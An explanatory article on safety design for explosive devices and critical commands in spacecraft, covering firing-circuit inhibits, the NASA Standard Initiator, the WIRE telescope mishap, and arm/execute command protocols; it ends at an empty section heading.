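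A normally closed pyrovalve has a metal barrier that stays unbroken until the valve fires. IAASS does not consider leakage past this barrier credible if it has been properly tested, so the number of failures the valve can tolerate depends on how many inhibits in the firing circuit keep it from firing.

The inhibits can be removed once the satellite is far enough away. For engines with up to 10 pounds of thrust (about 44 newtons), NASA set a minimum firing distance of 200 feet (61 metres) from the Shuttle, and it decided case by case for larger engines. Satellites with solid rocket motors normally had to coast for at least 45 minutes after separating at one foot per second or more. At one foot per second in a straight line, they would then be about 2,700 feet (820 metres) away. IAASS later replaced the single distance with a curve based on total thrust, to account for the heat, contamination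 and force an exhaust plume can impart to a nearby vehicle.

Closed isolation valves hold back only the propellant upstream of them. NASA describes an accident during the Apollo capsule's return from the Apollo-Soyuz mission. Steps performed out of order left the isolation valves closed while the guidance system was still commanding the thrusters to fire. Toxic nitrogen tetroxide vented from the thrusters and entered the cabin through its pressure relief valves, and one crew member lost consciousness.

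### The dispute over flight termination

A flight termination system destroys a rocket that strays off course by shutting down its engines and firing charges that rupture its propellant tanks. Manufacturers sell units that meet the launch range's requirements for uncrewed rockets, and rocket builders have begun to use the same models on rockets that carry people. In two bulletins published in March 2023, NASA objected that these units lack its standard protections against accidental firing.

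The range guards against accidental firing while people are nearby. Space Systems Command requires at least three independent inhibits in circuits whose low-voltage initiators could set off a destruct system, since an accident on the ground could kill many people. But according to NASA, the range allows the arm switch to be in ground equipment and to go unused once the ground crew has left. It requires monitoring of the inhibits that protect people on the ground, but not of those that block the fire command in flight.

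According to NASA, the range reasoned that an uncrewed rocket destroying itself by accident in flight would not endanger the public or the workers at the launch site, but a stray rocket that failed to destroy itself could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Designers working to the range's rules therefore concentrated on making sure the system fires when it should.

With a crew on board, an accidental firing of the destruct system could destroy the rocket before the escape system carries the crew clear. NASA compares this with a failure of the flight controls. If each system can tolerate one failure, a second failure in the flight controls makes the rocket lose control but still lets the crew escape, while a second failure in the destruct circuit may kill them outright. Equal failure tolerance therefore gives the crew less protection against destruct system failures than against flight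 control failures.

NASA notes that some recent crewed designs tolerated only one failure yet still complied with requirements written for fail-safe systems. In some programmes, power also reached the final inhibits all the time, even when no one intended to fire. NASA holds that the firing circuit should tolerate two failures and arm only when firing is imminent.

This argument also suggests how a programme might make the choice that the 2026 propulsion standard leaves to it. Tolerance of one failure may be enough if an escape system can still save the crew after the last inhibit fails, but the case for a third inhibit is much stronger if nothing can save them at that point.

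An extra inhibit makes the destruct system slightly less likely to work. Two redundant firing circuits with two inhibits each behave like the four-switch arrangement described earlier, which had odds of about 2 in a million of acting by accident and 4 in a million of failing to act. With the same odds for each switch, adding a third inhibit to each circuit cuts the odds of acting by accident to about 2 in a billion and raises the odds of failing to act to about 9 in a million.

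Shared causes would reduce the benefit, but the exchange still looks worthwhile if a crew's lives depend on it. It is less attractive for an uncrewed rocket, where the public would bear a slightly higher risk so that the owner is less likely to lose a vehicle. NASA argues that crewed rockets can and should meet both sets of requirements, as the Shuttle did, and does not ask the range to change its rules for uncrewed flights.

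The question now applies to software too. Autonomous flight termination systems use onboard data and stored rules to determine whether to destroy a rocket in flight. In a 2024 NASA bulletin, Lorraine Prokop explains that the agency must add crew-safety requirements to the range's rules for these systems and certify each crewed flight, even if the software has already flown on uncrewed rockets.

### What extra inhibits cost

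Each valve added in series could stick shut and starve the engine of propellant. Parallel branches solve this, but the number of valves grows quickly. To tolerate *a* valves stuck shut and *b* valves stuck open, a design needs at least (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) valves. Tolerating one of each takes four, and tolerating two of each takes nine. An engine that burns fuel with a separate oxidiser needs twice as many.

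If a function could cause a catastrophe either by acting or by failing to act, IAASS requires tolerance of two failures in both directions. Designers can often avoid needing nine valves per engine by adding spare thrusters. Each thruster can then have three valves in series, and a valve that sticks shut disables only that thruster.

Failure to act can also matter when the function is a way to escape a hazard. If the Shuttle's crew could not return a satellite's liquid propulsion system to a safe state after opening its isolation valve, NASA required a deployment system that could tolerate one failure. A single failure would then not prevent the crew from deploying a satellite they could no longer make safe.

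Once the propulsion system is active, NASA's 2026 standard requires only two inhibits against the loss of stored propellant while the spacecraft is docked or has landed on another world. Closing a third valve would reduce the risk of a leak, but it could trap liquid in another section of pipe, where warming would make the liquid expand and raise the pressure. That valve could also fail to open when the crew needs the engine to leave.

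## How is an explosive device kept from firing by accident?

Open switches protect an explosive device only against current that has to pass through them. Static electricity and radio waves can reach the charge by other routes, and faulty control electronics can close several switches at once. Engineers therefore also shield the wires, choose initiators that need a strong current, and leave the circuit unpowered until shortly before use. For some of the most dangerous charges, they put a solid barrier in the path of the explosion.

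### The NASA Standard Initiator

The NASA Standard Initiator (NSI) sets off many of the explosive devices on NASA's spacecraft. Engineers designed it in 1966 for the Apollo Moon missions, each of which used about 140. More than 100,000 had been made by 2000, according to *Propellant for the NASA Standard Initiator* (Hohmann, Tipton and Dutton, 2000). *Apollo Experience Report* (Falbo and Robinson, 1973) explains that using one design everywhere let NASA collect extensive test data on it and avoid qualifying a different initiator for each job.

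Two pins carry current into the NSI, where a thin bridgewire joins them. A mixture of powdered zirconium and potassium perchlorate surrounds the wire. The current heats the wire, which ignites the powder, and the burning powder throws out flame and hot particles that set off the next charge. The powder is extremely sensitive to sparks, including some too faint to see.

The bridgewire has a resistance of 1.05 ± 0.1 ohms, according to *NASA Standard Initiator Susceptibility to UHF and S-Band Radio Frequency Power*, a report on NASA tests. The no-fire current is one the initiator should withstand without firing. PacSci EMC's *Space Standard Initiator*, the specification of a commercial equivalent, sets this at 1 ampere for more than five minutes. The all-fire current, at which practically every unit should fire, is 3.5 amperes for the NASA Standard Initiator (NSI).

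The heat a wire produces rises with the square of the current, so the bridgewire gives off about 1 watt at the no-fire current and about 13 watts at the all-fire current. At 1 watt, heat escapes into the initiator's metal body fast enough to keep the powder below its ignition temperature. At 13 watts, the wire heats much faster than it can cool. Between the two currents, small differences between units determine whether one fires. A designer has to keep stray currents well below the no-fire current and the intended firing current well above the all-fire current.

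In 1997, an NSI failed to fire and open a valve in SAFER, a small nitrogen jetpack for rescuing astronauts who drift away during a spacewalk. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Pyrotechnic Devices and Firing Circuits* reproduces the review board's explanation. Engineers had designed the circuit to deliver 4.1 amperes, but it supplied a constant voltage. As the bridgewire heated up, its resistance rose from 1.09 to about 1.6 ohms, and the current fell to 2.8 amperes. That current is inside the gap, where an NSI may or may not fire, and gives it about a 60% chance of firing. A stray current of the same size could therefore set off an NSI by accident.

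Making the powder less sensitive would reduce accidents in the factory, but it can stop the initiator from working. In 1986, a batch of NSIs failed to fire at −260°F (−162°C), and the investigation lasted three years. Hohmann and colleagues trace the problem partly to the zirconium, which had become harder to ignite. They suggest suppliers may have left hafnium and hydrogen in the metal because purer powder was so dangerous to handle. In extreme cold, the powder also shrank slightly away from the bridgewire, so the wire could burn out before passing on enough heat. Manufacturers solved this by coating the wire with a thin layer of the explosive mixture.

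### Energy that gets around the switches

The first Apollo initiator had two bridgewires, so that one could fire the charge if the other failed. But static charge could build up between the two wires and jump across the powder, and Falbo and Robinson report that such discharges occasionally fired the device. About 50 volts between the wires was enough to degrade the explosive. An open relay farther up the circuit could not prevent these discharges, because the energy was already inside the initiator.

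The NSI has only one bridgewire. It also has a spark gap, a small break where a high voltage can jump harmlessly from the pins to the metal case. During Apollo, manufacturers tested every production unit by applying 25,000 volts between the pins and the case.

Radio energy is harder to keep out because the firing wires can act as an antenna. In the NASA tests, engineers fed radio power into live initiators between the pins and the case, the route they considered most likely in practice. Some fired when pulsed signals delivered only about 0.01 watts to the bridgewire, a hundredth of the power the wire withstands from a steady current. Heat from the wire probably doesn't explain this, so the pulses may have acted on the powder more directly.

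The same engineers simulated lightning by sending surges of up to 280 amperes along the metal shield around a firing cable. No initiator fired, and a sensor in place of the initiator detected no heating. These results don't contradict those of the radio tests, because the radio tests bypassed the shield.

A continuous shield enclosed Apollo's firing wires and relays. Engineers twisted the two wires of each pair together inside the shield, so that an outside magnetic field would induce nearly equal and opposite voltages in successive twists. They isolated the firing system from the spacecraft's other electrical systems and routed its wires away from cables that carried heavy currents.

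These protections don't help if a technician plugs a cable into the wrong device. The connectors on Apollo's initiators therefore had different slot patterns, so that a cable for one charge would not fit a similar charge nearby. Workers made each pattern by crimping some slots shut. Worn crimping tools sometimes left a slot open enough to accept the wrong plug, so NASA added checks on the tools and the finished initiators.

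### A circuit with three breaks

NASA's simplified example of a safe firing circuit has three inhibits in series with the initiator. Current from the power source passes through the arm inhibit and then the high-side inhibit before it reaches the initiator, and the low-side inhibit is on the return path. Each inhibit has its own command, labelled ARM, FIRE 1 and FIRE 2, and the initiator receives its firing current only when all three are closed.

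If the high-side and low-side inhibits both fail closed, the open arm inhibit still keeps power from the initiator. Monitors report the inhibits' states to the ground or crew.

Damaged wiring is more dangerous than a failed switch. If a live wire from the battery touches the wire between the high-side inhibit and the initiator, only the low-side inhibit still prevents a firing, though all three monitors might still show open switches. This is why the space station's rules also require one inhibit in the return wire.

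For this reason, NASA recommends dividing the equipment into fault containment regions, areas separated electrically and physically so that a fault in one does not spread to another. It places power and arming in separate regions and isolates the high-side path and its control logic from the low-side path and its control logic.

Requiring three commands also gives the circuit more ways to fail when it is supposed to fire. At the launch of Shuttle mission STS-112 in October 2002, one of two sets of charges that helped release the vehicle from the launch pad did not fire. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design, the controllers for that set had not received all three commands in the proper sequence. Engineers could confirm only that the arm signal had arrived. The Shuttle still left the pad because the other set of charges provided a backup.

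### Why the circuit stays unpowered

NASA advises arming the circuit only when firing is imminent, which limits the time in which a false signal at the fire switches could do harm. For example, a four-month mission lasts about 10 million seconds. If operators arm the circuit for only 10 of them, a false signal at a random time has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring while the circuit is armed.

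That calculation applies only to brief faults that happen at random times. A fire switch that has failed closed stays closed and will pass current whenever someone arms the circuit, so operators need to check the monitors before arming it. The calculation also ignores faults caused by arming the circuit or switching on the equipment, which happen when a fault is most dangerous.

Late arming also makes an unexpected armed signal a clear warning that something is wrong, because the circuit is normally unpowered. If power reached the final inhibits throughout a flight, the circuit would always be armed, and its state would not indicate whether anyone intended to fire.

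NASA adds in its companion bulletin that the arm function should ideally be in a separate assembly from the final switches, so that a fault in the switch unit is less likely to supply it with firing power.

### What 16.5 decibels means

For crewed spacecraft, NASA requires any stray signal on the firing wires to be at least 16.5 decibels below the initiator's no-fire limit. On the wires that control the firing circuit, the required margin is 6 decibels. The bulletin doesn't state whether these figures compare currents or powers. A decibel is a way of expressing a ratio, and the usual conversions are:

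power ratio = 10^(dB/10)

current or voltage ratio = 10^(dB/20)

| Margin | Ratio of currents or voltages | Ratio of powers |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 dB | 6.7 | 45 |
| 6 dB | 2 | 4 |

Both columns describe the same margin if the resistance stays constant, because power is proportional to the square of current and 6.7 squared is about 45. For an NSI with a no-fire current of 1 ampere, stray current must therefore stay below about 0.15 amperes. That current would produce about 0.023 watts in the bridgewire, about 1/45 of the power at the no-fire limit.

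An engineer who mixed the two columns and divided the no-fire *power* by 6.7 would accept about 0.16 watts, or about 0.39 amperes. That is more than two and a half times the correct current limit.

The 6-decibel margin on the control wires means that if a switch turns on at 2 volts, noise on its control wire must not exceed 1 volt. NASA can presumably accept a smaller margin on these wires than on the firing wires because noise that turns on one switch leaves the others off, while noise on the firing wires acts directly on the initiator.

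The radio tests suggest that designers also have to choose the right no-fire limit. The 0.023-watt limit is based on a steady current through the bridgewire, but some initiators fired when pulsed radio signals delivered only about 0.01 watts to it. A firing line could therefore meet the 16.5-decibel requirement, calculated from that limit, and still be unsafe near a powerful radar. To establish the margin, engineers have to compare stray radio energy with the level at which that kind of radio energy fires initiators.

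### Blocking the explosion

A safe-and-arm device is designed to keep the main charge from exploding even if the initiator fires by accident. In a typical design, the explosion must pass from the initiator through a small transfer charge to reach the main charge. The transfer charge sits in a rotor, a metal cylinder that can turn inside the housing.

In the safe position, the rotor holds the transfer charge out of line and places solid metal between the initiator and the main charge. If the initiator fires, the metal blocks its flame and hot particles. Switches on the same shaft disconnect the initiator from the firing circuit and connect its two pins to each other, which gives stray current in the wires a path with less resistance than the bridgewire.

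A safing pin, usually with a "remove before flight" flag, locks the shaft in this position, so the rotor cannot turn even if the motor receives an arm command. A technician pulls the pin out late in the launch preparations. When the arm command comes, the motor rotates the shaft until the transfer charge lines up with the initiator and the main charge. The switches on the shaft disconnect the initiator's pins from each other and connect them to the firing circuit. A fire command can set off the main charge only after these steps.

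Technicians can read the rotor's position through a window or from a pointer on the shaft. Electrical contacts in a separate circuit report the same position remotely. Both show the rotor's actual position, which may differ from the commanded one if dirt or worn parts jam it. If the motor still works, another command can turn the rotor back to safe.

Some barriers, called ordnance interrupters, have no initiator of their own and block the explosive path between two charges. *FTS Commonality*, a standard for flight termination systems at US test ranges, covers these interrupters separately from safe-and-arm devices with low-voltage initiators.

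Plugs are a simpler way to break the electrical path. An arming plug is a connector that completes the firing circuit when a technician fits it, often through an opening on the outside of the spacecraft. Until then, the circuit has a gap that no command can close. A safe plug can sit in the same socket before the arming plug is fitted and connect the initiator's wires to each other. If that connection has a resistance of 0.01 ohms, only about 1% of a stray current reaching the plug will flow through the 1.05-ohm bridgewire.

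The ECSS standard on explosive devices (2008) and the corresponding ISO standard (2020) treat safe plugs, arming plugs, test plugs and safe-and-arm devices as separate items. Both also list the Faraday cap, a metal cover that shields an initiator's pins from radio energy and static before anyone connects the wires.

All these devices deal with threats that can bypass an open relay or make it close.

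| Device | Threat it stops that a relay may not | Threat that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Faraday cap | Static or radio energy that reaches the initiator's bare pins | Anything that happens after technicians remove the cap |
| Safe plug | Stray current that arises in the wiring beyond the relay | Energy picked up between the plug and the initiator |
| Arming plug left out | A false command or electrical fault that closes the relay | Energy picked up between the socket and the initiator |
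| Safe-and-arm device in its safe position | An initiator that fires for any reason | Fire or impact that sets off the main charge directly, or a false arm command once the pin is out |

Caps and plugs mainly protect people on the ground. Technicians must fit the arming plugs before launch for the charges to work in flight, and nobody can remove them afterwards. A safe-and-arm device can stay safe until after launch, but it adds more weight and has a moving part that must work.

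### The loss of WIRE

NASA lost a space telescope in 1999 because its firing electronics briefly malfunctioned when they were switched on. The Wide-Field Infrared Explorer (WIRE) was a small satellite built to survey distant galaxies for four months. It carried frozen hydrogen to keep its infrared detectors below 7 kelvin, or about −266°C. A cover over the telescope kept out heat from the Sun and Earth, and explosive charges were meant to release it after the spacecraft had settled in orbit.

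WIRE reached orbit on 4 March. The hydrogen had warmed slightly since the ground crew disconnected the cooling equipment, and operators wanted to cool it again by quickly opening a vent. During the first contact, through an antenna in Antarctica, they sent four commands about a second apart. The first two turned on the two power supplies of the pyrotechnic electronics box, the third armed the box, and the fourth fired the charge that opened the vent.

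NASA's *WIRE Mishap Investigation Board Report* (1999) reconstructs the next few seconds from telemetry. At 47.2 seconds past the minute, the data showed that the box had power. At 47.5 seconds, the spacecraft's rotation increased sharply. The arm command did not register until 49.0 seconds, and the command to open the vent did not register until 49.6, so something had fired before anyone armed the circuit.

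The operators did not notice because they expected escaping gas to turn the spacecraft a little, and the vent's telemetry looked normal. Everett, Correll and colleagues write in *Recovery of the Wide-Field Infrared Explorer Spacecraft* that detailed analysis revealed the order of events only after a month. They conclude that switching on the box had fired all its charges, including the ones that held the cover.

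The fault on WIRE lay in how the box started. A programmable logic chip controlled both the arming relay and the transistors that fired the charges. This type of chip follows its designer's logic only after an internal circuit, called a charge pump, has started. Until then, its outputs can take any value, and nothing blocked them from reaching the electronics that operated the relay and transistors.

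The designers had included a reset to put the logic in a safe state, but it took effect only on a tick of the box's clock, and the clock's crystal oscillator needed time to start. For several milliseconds, then, the chip's internal memory cells could hold random values, including ones that meant "arm" and "fire". NASA's board found that either the chip's start-up or the delayed reset could have fired the charges on its own, and that the two might also have acted together. It found no sign that any component had failed.

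The power supply made the problem worse. A relay connected the box to the spacecraft's 28-volt battery, giving the firing transistors full power almost instantly. The 5-volt supply for the logic rose more slowly, so for a moment the box had enough power to fire the charges but no working controller.

Without the cover, heat entered the telescope at about 100 times the rate its designers had planned for. The hydrogen turned to gas and rushed out through a vent with a T-shaped end, which was meant to send gas equally in opposite directions. Barrowman's *WIRE Case Study* explains that the strong flow struck a nearby structure and pushed the spacecraft sideways. The resulting torque was about twice what the magnetic control system could resist, and WIRE eventually spun at more than 60 revolutions per minute.

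The larger hydrogen tank, which should have lasted 120 days, was empty in less than 12 hours. The smaller one was empty 35 hours after launch. NASA declared the science mission lost on 8 March. Engineers later stopped the spin, and scientists used the spacecraft's star tracker, a small camera that helps determine its orientation, to study vibrations in stars.

### Tests that looked for the wrong thing

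The box passed its tests because the test equipment differed slightly from the spacecraft. At the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah, which built the instrument, engineers powered the box from a laboratory supply that took 150 to 200 milliseconds to reach full voltage. This slow rise hid a fault that lasted about 2 milliseconds. Later tests on an engineering model showed that the engineers would have seen the fault with the same supply if they had connected it through a relay.

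After delivery, the team could not safely open the cover or the vent, so it used a device that imitated the explosive charges. According to Barrowman, the device's designers focused on checking that a charge received the right current when it was supposed to fire, and gave little thought to checking that it received none at other times. The device also failed to imitate a real charge accurately for the first 21 milliseconds, and the entire fault occurred within that time.

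Even so, the device registered an unexpected signal when engineers switched on the box, which they attributed to the device being too sensitive. When they immediately repeated the test, the signal did not reappear, because the chip's behaviour depended on how long it had been without power. The team switched it on every day during testing, but it was off for about two weeks before launch.

The design also went unreviewed, because it was unfinished at the project's main system review and a change of managers later caused the team to overlook a make-up review. NASA's board concluded that specialists in pyrotechnic circuits would have found the fault. James Watzin, who managed the project, agrees in a response to Barrowman's study that poor communication made the team miss that chance. But he doubts that even a complete test with better equipment would have caught such a subtle fault. The later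 tests show that this is too pessimistic as a general claim, though a test run a day after the previous one might well have missed the fault.

A realistic test can also miss a design error. When the Shuttle released the ACTS satellite, firing the main explosive cord also set off the backup and slightly damaged the Shuttle. The NASA Office of Logic Design notes that end-to-end tests had validated the faulty design because they checked whether the circuit matched the design, not whether it did what it was supposed to do.

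### What would have saved the telescope

WIRE had separate commands to arm and to fire, but the same chip controlled both, so a single start-up fault could remove both barriers. Operators had also followed the advice to keep the circuit unpowered until shortly before use. This limited the time in which a random fault could fire a charge, but it did not protect against a fault caused by turning on the power.

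An independent arm inhibit would very probably have prevented the loss if it had stayed open while the box started. The chip's false signals would then have reached transistors that had no firing power. Operators would have closed the inhibit a few seconds later, after the clock was running and the reset had put the logic in its safe state. NASA's board recommended this kind of separate inhibit, especially for systems that can arm all their charges at once.

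The 2023 definition of arming includes both supplying power to the final inhibits and starting the electronics that control them. A designer who used one relay to do both at once would repeat WIRE's mistake, unless other hardware held the fire switches open until the logic had settled.

Separate high-side and low-side inhibits would have helped only if their control logic did not start up in the same uncontrolled way. Two identical chips in different boxes could both produce false signals if one relay powered both at once. Better shielding and larger noise margins would have made no difference, because the charges received a real firing current. Monitors could have recorded the fault, but nobody could have responded within a few milliseconds.

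The vent was due to open within about three seconds, so firing its charge early did little harm by itself. The mission failed because the same event also released the cover before the operators wanted it open. A safe-and-arm device in the cover's explosive path would have prevented this, because a motor cannot turn a rotor into line within a few milliseconds. However, the device would have added weight to a small spacecraft, and if it had jammed, the cover would have permanently blocked the telescope's view. A separately commanded relay for the cover's charges would have stopped this particular fault with less hardware.

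## How do separate arm and execute commands work?

An independent relay would very probably have saved WIRE from its faulty electronics, but it would not have stopped an operator from closing the relay and firing the wrong charge. Separate arm and execute commands are the usual protection against a mistaken or mistimed command. While the system is unarmed, a single stray command of either kind cannot set it off.

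In its 2025 standard, ECSS requires that no telecommand lead to the loss of the mission if it runs at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration. The two command actions that ECSS requires for mission-critical functions serve this more general rule. In an explanatory note, ECSS suggests two independent telecommands, such as ARM and FIRE, as a way for these functions to meet it.

The note specifies "independent" commands, but the two-action requirement specifies only "separate" ones. Two commands in the same script are separate but not independent, because one mistake can send both. This difference matters most when a spacecraft is too far away for operators to send the second command live.

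### From safe to armed and back

Engineers can describe the protocol as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. The table shows typical rules, though the details differ between missions.

| Event | If safe | If armed | If executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm command | Become armed and start a timer | Stay armed | Reject the command |
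| Execute command | Reject the command and report it | Start the action | Reject the command |
| Cancel command | Stay safe | Return to safe | Stop the action if that is still possible |
| Timer runs out | Does not apply | Return to safe | Stop the action if that is still possible |
| Action finishes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Return to safe |

An execute command that arrives while the system is safe must have no later effect. If the software queued it, the next arm command would start the action at once. The software should discard the command and report it, because its arrival means that somebody made a mistake or an arm command was lost.

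Operators may repeat an arm command when they are not sure the first one arrived. The repeat must not start the action, and it should not disarm the system. ECSS rules out "flip/flop" commands, which switch something on the first time and off the next. If arming worked that way, an operator who had sent two arm commands over a poor link would not know whether the system was armed.

Designers also have to decide whether a repeated arm command restarts the timer. Restarting it gives operators a full period after each command, but a faulty source that kept sending the command could keep the system armed indefinitely. Without a restart, operators who need more time have to cancel and arm again.

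The executing state often needs its own time limit. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft with a defective countdown timer. Engineers had written a software patch for it, but an upload of new mission software omitted the patch. The thrusters kept firing after the planned shutdown time, and the mission ended. The project had planned an independent "watchdog" timer but never built it because it lacked the resources.

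Operators need to know whether the commanded action happened. A firing current may last only milliseconds and fall between two telemetry samples. ECSS therefore requires the spacecraft to record important events too brief for normal sampling and report them afterwards.

### How long should a system stay armed?

Few missions publish their timeout values. One exception is HESSI, a small NASA satellite for studying solar flares. According to Spectrum Astro's *Flight Software Operations Manual* (2000), a command to switch on HESSI's transmitter has no effect unless an enable command arrived within the previous 10 seconds. The manual gives range safety as the reason, presumably because radio energy near a launch pad can set off explosive initiators.

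The enable also ends when operators switch the transmitter on, switch it off or send a disable command. Each enable therefore allows only one switch-on, and telemetry shows whether the enable is still active.

Ten seconds is long enough for a satellite in low orbit, but it would not be enough everywhere. If operators want to see that a system has armed before they send the execute command, the armed period must last at least

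*T* = 2*d* + *r* + *h*

Here *d* is the one-way signal delay, *r* is the longest wait for the next telemetry report, and *h* is the time operators need to read the report and respond. The delay counts twice because the report has to reach Earth and the execute command has to travel back to the spacecraft.

In low orbit, *d* is a few thousandths of a second, so if telemetry arrives once a second, operators have about 9 of the 10 seconds to respond. At the Moon's distance, the delay is 1.3 seconds each way, which would leave them about 6.4 seconds. At 20 light-minutes, the round trip alone takes 40 minutes, which is 240 times HESSI's limit. If the system stayed armed for at least that long, a false execute signal at a random time would be at least 240 times as likely to arrive while it was armed.

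### Load, verify and execute

An arm command normally shows only that the system is ready. Space Shuttle flight controllers could also check the content of a command after it reached the spacecraft and before it ran. *Commanding 1102*, a NASA training workbook (Brown, Merritt and Dell'Osso, 1988), calls this a two-stage command. The Shuttle's computer held the command in a buffer, a temporary store, and radioed a copy back to mission control. A computer there compared the copy with the original bit by bit and sent the execute command if they matched. If they didn't, controllers had to clear the buffer and send the command again, or correct the wrong words one at a time.

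For some commands, a controller made the comparison on a screen that marked errors with an asterisk, and sent the execute command by hand. Brown and colleagues warn that the ground computer did not stop a controller from executing a command that the Shuttle had stored incorrectly.

The Shuttle's computer executed single-stage commands as soon as it had validated them. Controllers could verify these commands only by looking for their effects in telemetry, which is too late if the effect is irreversible.

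ECSS calls for a separate execute command for critical register loads so that an error in the data can be caught before the value is used. If a register holds the length of an engine burn in seconds, changing one bit can turn 60 (0111100 in binary) into 124 (1111100). Reading the register back would reveal the error, but an arm command that only prepared the engine would not.

This comparison detects only differences between what the ground sent and what the spacecraft stored. It would not have caught the outdated pointing command that cut off contact with Voyager 2, because that command arrived intact.

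### The Shuttle's destruct sequence

An officer on the ground could destroy the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters if the vehicle strayed off course. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes the procedure. About five minutes before the boosters ignited, ground commands armed the safe-and-arm device, which opened the explosive path. To destroy the boosters in flight, the officer would send the "arm" command several times, pause for one second, and then send the "fire" command several times or until the boosters broke up. The fire command discharged a capacitor, which set off a detonator. The explosion then travelled to a shaped charge that cut the booster's casing along 70% of its length.

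Sending each command several times makes the system more likely to work when needed. Suppose each radio message has a 10% chance of getting lost. With one arm and one fire command, the chance that both arrive is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With three of each, the chance that at least one of each kind arrives is (1 − 0.1³)², or about 99.8%. This assumes that each message is lost independently, so the benefit is smaller if a blocked antenna can stop every message. The extra commands do no harm, because a repeated arm command leaves the system armed and the charge can explode only once.

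NASA doesn't explain the one-second pause, which may have given the electronics time to respond to the arm command. The pause is too short for an officer to reconsider, so the sequence protects against stray and garbled signals much better than against a wrong decision. This is a reasonable choice because people on the ground could die if the system acts too late.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its 1986 flight. Its two boosters flew out of the fireball, and the range safety officer used the system to destroy them 110 seconds after launch.

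The Shuttle's onboard computers used a similar pair of commands to light its boosters. *SRB Ignition*, a description of the launch, explains that the main engines had to reach 90% of their thrust within three seconds. If any of them failed, the engines shut down and the vehicle began returning to a safe state. Otherwise, a command called "fire 1" armed the boosters three seconds before liftoff, and the computers ignited them at zero. A launch could therefore be stopped safely until the boosters ignited, even after the main engines had started.

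### Command interleaving

Two commands give little protection if a single fault can bypass the software that handles them. For example, a program might store "armed" as one bit and check it before firing. A charged particle could flip that bit, or corrupt an address so that the processor jumps past the check to the firing instructions.

Williams (2026), in *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software*, proposes a design in which no two such faults can trigger the action. It divides the action into steps that alternate between software and hardware, and three messages from outside the system have to arrive in the right order. The messages must come from at least two independent sources. For example, the outer door of an airlock could open as follows:

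1. The door's control hardware starts in a state in which it cannot accept settings. A person authorises the opening, and the software then makes the hardware configurable.
2. Sensors report that the inner door is shut and that the pressure is the same on both sides of the outer door. The software then configures the hardware, using data from the first two messages.
3. The command to open arrives. The software checks its evidence that all three messages came and passes the necessary data to the hardware, which opens the door.

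Most importantly, the hardware needs data that the system does not contain until the messages arrive. If a fault makes the processor jump straight to the last step, the hardware has the wrong settings and the software has no valid data to give it. Checking a password against a stored copy would be weaker, because the correct password would already be in memory and one fault could reverse the result of the check.

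Williams also recommends leaving each part of the hardware disabled until just before the system needs it. If a trigger signal passes through two bits, either of which could cause a false trigger by flipping, and each bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping during some period, the chance of a false trigger is about 2 in 1,000. If a separate enable bit is off and would also have to flip, the chance falls to about 2 in a million. This calculation treats the flips as independent, so a burst of radiation or a voltage surge that affected the whole chip could make the true figure much higher.

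The software should time out and return to a safe state if any of the three messages doesn't arrive. Williams supports the design with a logical analysis of each state rather than test results. The analysis covers two independent faults but excludes deliberate attacks and misuse of an authorised channel. An authorised operator with a mistaken plan could still open the airlock if the sensors reported suitable conditions.

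### When to try again

Williams advises against any automatic retry of an irreversible action. The action may have succeeded but its acknowledgement got lost, so a retry could perform it twice. If the first attempt fails, the system should require a new authorisation.

Despite this advice, it makes sense for the officer in the destruct procedure to keep sending the fire command until the boosters break up. A person is sending it, the same charge can't explode twice, and failing to act could kill people. By contrast, repeating an engine burn command could cause a second burn and use more propellant.

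A designer can let operators repeat a message without repeating the action. The student group CalgaryToSpace attaches the sending time to each command, and its satellite ignores any command whose sending time it has already received, according to the group's *Telecommand Spec*. Operators can send the same message five times to get it through a poor link, and the satellite will run it once. To repeat the action, they have to issue a new command with a new time.

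### Twenty minutes from Earth

Suppose a spacecraft 20 light-minutes away must open a pyrovalve at 12:00. The operators want to confirm that the circuit is armed before sending the execute command, and they need five minutes to decide.

| Time | On Earth | At the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:55 | Operators send the arm command | |
| 11:15 | | The circuit arms and telemetry reports it |
| 11:35 | Operators see that the circuit is armed | |
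| 11:40 | Operators send the execute command | |
| 12:00 | | The valve opens |
| 12:20 | Operators see the result | |

The circuit stays armed for 45 minutes. When the operators send the execute command at 11:40, their newest telemetry is 20 minutes old. If a fault appears at 11:21, they learn of it at 11:41, and a cancellation sent immediately reaches the spacecraft at 12:01, a minute after the valve opens.

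The operators could instead send the two commands 10 seconds apart, without waiting for confirmation. The circuit would then be armed for only 10 seconds, but if an interruption in the radio link blocked either command, the operators would have no time to notice and resend it. Some manoeuvres also require a spacecraft to turn its antenna away from Earth.

Engineers have to store both commands on board to combine a short armed period with reliable timing. ECSS calls these deferred commands and mentions the onboard schedule as one way to run a critical telecommand. Operators could load the schedule days earlier, check it, and have it arm the circuit at 11:59:50 and open the valve at 12:00:00.

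However, if one script holds both commands, sending the execute command no longer takes a second decision. An operator can set off the whole sequence with one mistake, such as starting the script on the wrong day or loading an old version. The 10-second gap still limits exposure to stray signals, but nobody on the ground can use it to intervene. Such a script still contains the two separate command actions that ECSS requires. ECSS also counts the ground as the source of every command that an onboard schedule releases, so the source label doesn't show whether anyone has approved the action recently.

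HESSI's design offers a way to keep a second decision when commands run from a stored sequence. The satellite has critical control bits, including separate bits to enable and carry out the release of its solar panels. According to Spectrum Astro, stored command sequences can change one of these critical bits only if the ground has explicitly allowed changes to that bit.

The same idea could work for the distant pyrovalve. The operators would load the script a week ahead but send a separate permission at 11:30 on the day, after checking the latest telemetry. The permission would arrive at 11:50 and expire at 12:05. It would not power the firing circuit, which would still be armed for only 10 seconds. If somebody started the script on the wrong day, its commands would have no effect.

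This arrangement also partly satisfies Williams's rule against storing authorisation codes, which a script containing everything needed to fire would break. If the permission carried data that the firing hardware needs, the spacecraft would hold a complete set for at most 15 minutes. The drawback is that the valve stays shut if the permission doesn't get through. That may be acceptable if the operators can try again the next day, but not if the spacecraft has only one chance to enter orbit.

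### Objections to the two-step design

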